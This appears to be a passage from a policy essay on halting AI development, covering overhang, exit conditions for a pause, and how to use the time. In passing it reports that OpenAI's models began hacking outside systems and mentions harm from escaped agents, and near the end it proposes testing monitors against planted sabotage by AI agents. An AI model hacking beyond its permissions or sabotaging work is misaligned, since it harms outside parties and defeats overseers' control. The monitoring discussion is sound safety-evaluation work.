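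OpenAI did delay its own public offering. Altman ruled one out for 2026 because the company had too much safety work to do, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The delay may make it easier for OpenAI to pause again, since a private company does not have to answer to the stock market every quarter. But OpenAI would still face financial pressure. At the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would also want a return. On the day the companies signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

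Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that the AI industry could measure success as airlines do, by whether planes arrive on time and don't crash. Airlines have a strong commercial reason to be safe, because passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash. AI companies have a weaker one, because most of the people harmed by an escaped agent would not be their customers. Amodei is more optimistic about market forces. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. That may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but few companies would give up months of progress to attract a few more recruits.

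Most Americans would like AI to slow down. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought progress was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never built. The institute campaigns for that policy, but the independent polls also found widespread concern about AI.

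Opinion varies more elsewhere. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The polls also record only what people say about AI when asked, and don't measure how long they would wait for a new medicine or whether they would still want to slow down if China did not.

According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats will control both houses of the US Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation. Trump could veto any bill they pass, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

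## How can a pause end without a rush to catch up?

OpenAI's halt of September 2026 lasted 11 days, too short for much unused progress to build up. During a halt of a year or more, companies could keep buying chips and inventing better training methods, then use them all at once when it ended. These unused resources and methods are called overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how quickly the leading developers could improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. A large overhang could cancel the delay that a halt had achieved, or make the following months more dangerous than if nobody had stopped.

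### Chips, algorithms and finished models

An overhang in AI can take three forms. A company may have chips that it is not allowed to use for training, methods that it has not yet applied to a large model, or a capable model that it has built but not put to work. The form depends on what the limit restricts:

| Limit | What builds up | What companies can do when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Chips and algorithms | Train much larger models with better methods |
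| Pretraining loss | Algorithms | Apply years of discoveries to the next model |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Chips | Move chips from customers back to research |
| Waiting period before using a model for research | Finished models | Put the models to work at once |
| Ban on research into algorithms | Chips | Train larger models with old methods |

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang. They worry most about unused algorithms, which a rival could steal and use while their inventor was still keeping to the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic shares this concern and expects companies under a pretraining limit to spend the time finding better ways to train. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run achieves little, also because research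 continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

### How much of the delay survives

Suppose that AI normally advances by 1 unit a year. Developers halt for a year, then advance at 3 units a year until they are back on the old trend line. They get there half a year after the halt ends, at level 1.5, and every level below that arrives later than it would have:

| Level | Arrival without a halt | Arrival with a halt | Delay |
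|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 18 months | 18 months | None |

The halt therefore delays the danger by four months if AI becomes dangerous at level 1, even though developers later make up all the lost ground, but it doesn't delay the danger at all if AI becomes dangerous only at level 2.

The two extremes are full catch-up and progress resuming at its old rate, which would make the whole year's delay permanent. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between them. If developers could recover only half of the lost year, they would do so within three months, and every later level of progress would arrive six months late.

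Catching up is difficult partly because developers learn from each model how to train the next. A company that skipped several model sizes would probably waste some of its compute on mistakes. A halt would also reduce the revenue, investment and researchers that new models bring in. After a very long halt, the industry might resume more slowly than before, as American reactor builders did.

Slower growth in computing power may also slow the discovery of algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this effect on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It concludes that this length grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so slowing one slows the other equally. But the model excludes rapid self-improvement by AI through better software alone, which many supporters of a pause fear. It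 also assumes that experiments slow down, whereas a cap on individual training runs would let them continue.

Some algorithms are hard to discover without large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers under a cap might overlook such a method, which would reduce the overhang. Or they might record it as a minor improvement, then find that it worked far better than expected once the cap was lifted.

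### When the speed itself is dangerous

The example so far treats a month of delay as equally useful whenever it comes. AI Impacts argues that time is more valuable close to the dangerous level, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are facing. Governments and auditors would also keep up more easily with steady progress than with a sudden jump.

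Suppose again that AI becomes dangerous at level 1. Without a halt, developers spend six months below level 0.5 and six months between 0.5 and 1. With the halt, they spend 14 months below level 0.5 but, because they rush to catch up, only two between 0.5 and 1. The halt adds eight early months and removes four late ones, so it makes things worse if a late month is worth more than two early months.

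A later halt changes the result. If developers stop at level 0.75 for a year, the final stretch lasts 16 months instead of six. Bostrom's timing model favours a late pause for a similar reason. But timing a late pause requires knowing roughly where the danger begins, and developers who wait for level 0.75 will be too late if it begins at 0.7.

In December 2026 Larsen and colleagues modelled how a limit on capabilities, a shift of compute away from research and a waiting period would each change the course of AI progress. They warn that a company released from a limit, or willing to break it, could very quickly return close to the original trend. But they argue that a temporary overhang is harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. They add that there may be no rush to catch up, because the limits might last or governments might lift them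 gradually.

They are right that an overhang does not always make a halt pointless. But nobody has measured how much more a late month is worth than an early one, and it could easily be worth more than twice as much. They favour slowing down now because they think control of AI, security against theft and society's preparations are all inadequate. Those are good reasons to want more time, but the same weaknesses also make a sudden rush at the end more dangerous.

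### Four ways to end a halt

A fixed date is the simplest exit condition. Everyone can see when it arrives, and nobody has to fear a permanent ban. However, safety research may not be finished by then, and rivals can keep advancing until they reach the limit. A company that was a year behind the leader could catch up during a one-year halt, so more companies would be ready to race when it ended. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position.

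The parties could instead wait for a safety milestone, as Pachocki proposes for his common limits. This ties the length of the halt to its purpose, and Bostrom finds that a rule for responding to test results can do better than any fixed delay. But the milestone must be reachable during the halt. If developers had to prove they could control a more capable model but were forbidden to train one, even for study, they might never be able to resume.

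The milestone that ends a pause can also be procedural. The US government lifted its 2014 pause on gain-of-function research once it had a framework for reviewing proposals, although people still disagreed about the risks. This kind of milestone is easier to meet, but meeting it shows only that somebody will examine the danger.

A third option is to continue the halt until the parties vote to resume. The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose that five governments each have an 80% chance of judging correctly whether it is safe to resume, and that their errors are independent. If resuming is safe, a majority will vote for it 94% of the time, but all five will agree only 33% of the time. If it is unsafe, a majority will wrongly approve it about 6% of the time, and all five will do so about 0.03% of the time. Unanimity therefore makes sense if a premature restart could be irreversible, but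 it will often keep a safe technology from people who need it.

Finally, the parties could raise the limit in steps. In the example above, they might allow 1.5 units of progress a year after the halt instead of 3. Developers would then take two years to regain the old trend line, and level 1 would arrive eight months late instead of four. If the limit rose by only 1 unit a year, the full year's delay would remain, but so would the overhang, and anyone who broke the agreement could still leap ahead. A somewhat faster schedule gives up part of the delay to use up the overhang safely.

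AI Impacts prefers a gradually rising ceiling, or safety audits of each training run, to a ceiling that expires. Plan A also relies on a ceiling that rises in steps. Leicht would combine input limits, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence. These rules can work together, with a safety test determining whether the next step happens and the speed limit determining its size.

### Pause or moratorium?

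Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, prefers a moratorium to a pause. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that development should resume only if society finds a compelling case for it, not automatically. He thinks nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has legitimate authority to create it.

The difference matters most if the evidence is still unclear when the time is up. Under a pause, people who think AI is dangerous must then persuade everyone else to extend it, whereas under a moratorium, those who want to resume must make the case. Ord's choice is reasonable if a mistake could kill everyone, since a delay, unlike extinction, can be ended later. It is harder to justify if the danger is smaller, because people would die waiting for treatments while governments debated whether the case for resuming was compelling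 enough.

Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, let chips accumulate, or leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race. But he thinks it could also become normal. If investors stopped expecting it to end soon, they would invest less in chips and companies that could pay off only if development restarted, and the moratorium would become easier to maintain. This is an advantage over a pause with a known end, which gives investors a reason to keep preparing.

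He also suggests that governments could keep chips from piling up by restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment, or that the United States and China could destroy equal numbers of chips. He recalls that the Cold War rivals cut bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side could see them. Destroying chips would be expensive, but it would reduce the overhang directly instead of relying on people not to use it.

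Some people fear that a halt without an end date would become permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and promised to review the decision by 1990. Ending the moratorium takes three-quarters of the votes. In 1994 the members accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches but have never used it to allow commercial whaling. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

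Whalers can fairly say that the other members changed the purpose of the halt, since many governments agreed to it to let whale populations recover but later came to oppose whaling altogether. Ord would probably find this less troubling, since he believes that changes in moral norms can achieve what incentives cannot. Still, a country asked to give up AI temporarily would have reason to remember what happened with whaling. Bostrom notes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a treaty of unlimited duration, although both men seem to want superintelligence eventually.

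One compromise is to let a halt expire unless its supporters renew it. The American budget clause that blocks trials of embryo editing works this way, and Congress has renewed it every year since first passing it in 2015. This shows that a halt with an expiry date can last, but also that renewal can become routine, so a government might have to publish its reasons each time.

### What the parties prepare for

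The rule for ending a pause affects behaviour from the first day, because each party prepares for the ending it expects. A company that expects to resume on 1 January will have its chips, data and staff ready by 31 December. Its rivals will see the preparations and may suspect that it has already started.

A known end date also weakens the threat of retaliation, and that threat can keep countries cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the final round, neither country has any later cooperation to lose, so each can expect the other to cheat. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. If the end date is uncertain, cooperation can survive as long as each country thinks the agreement is likely enough to reach the next round. With the payoffs used earlier, the chance must be at least two-thirds. Relaxing the pause in steps also helps,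 because a country that cheats at one step could lose permission to take the next.

People expect different things from a vague milestone. If companies agree to wait until they can monitor AI "adequately", a company that wants to resume can point to any improvement, and an opponent of resuming can point to any remaining weakness. Both may sign because each expects to win that argument, so the vagueness makes the agreement easier to reach but harder to keep. Pachocki wants milestones to be concrete, but Larsen and colleagues note that he does not say who would judge whether companies have met them.

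A more precise condition might require a monitor to catch all 300 acts of sabotage that an outside auditor had planted in an AI agent's work. If the planted acts were typical of real sabotage, this result would give 95% confidence that the monitor would miss no more than about 1% of such acts. Real sabotage by a more capable model might look different, so the auditor would have to keep inventing new tests. The parties could also set a date to review the milestone in case it proved impossible to meet.

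In Lifland's proposal, how the pause ends depends on China. He wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If the talks failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This condition makes the pause easier for Americans to accept, since they wouldn't have to lose the race. But it also gives any company that wants to resume a reason to declare that the talks have failed.

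These details are hard to settle in an emergency. Leicht expects politicians alarmed by rapid progress to resort to blunt measures, such as shutting down a company or banning new models, if nobody has prepared anything better. A halt ordered that way would probably have no exit condition.

### Using the time

Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that people must use the time well. Researchers could spend it on understanding models' reasoning and building better monitors. Companies could secure their models against theft, and defenders could repair the software flaws that existing models have found. Leicht points out that passing a law can take longer than developing a new generation of AI, so legislators would benefit too.

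A short halt may not allow time for most of this. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, though Amodei is more optimistic that the right choices can make it that small. If Lifland is right, the first priority in a short halt should be to arrange a longer one, as Dean and Larsen propose, starting with ways to verify it.

People would need to choose their measures before the halt began to be able to judge afterwards whether they had used the time well. Effort is the easiest to check. If a company's audited records showed that safety research received the same staff and compute as before, the halt would have added time but no extra effort. Results matter more, and Lorica plans to track two in 2027: how much of the work on new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

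The results also need a baseline, because safety research would have made some progress without a halt. Suppose monitors miss 20% of planted sabotage when a halt begins, and this figure has been halving every year. If they miss 10% a year later, researchers have kept up their usual pace, though safety has still improved relative to the models' capabilities, which have not advanced. If they miss 5%, researchers have done two years' work in one. Auditors should then repeat the test on the first models that companies train after the halt, since a monitor that works on old models may fail on new ones. If the miss rate returned to 20%, most of the apparent gain would have been lost, and there would be a good case for stopping again before the next step.
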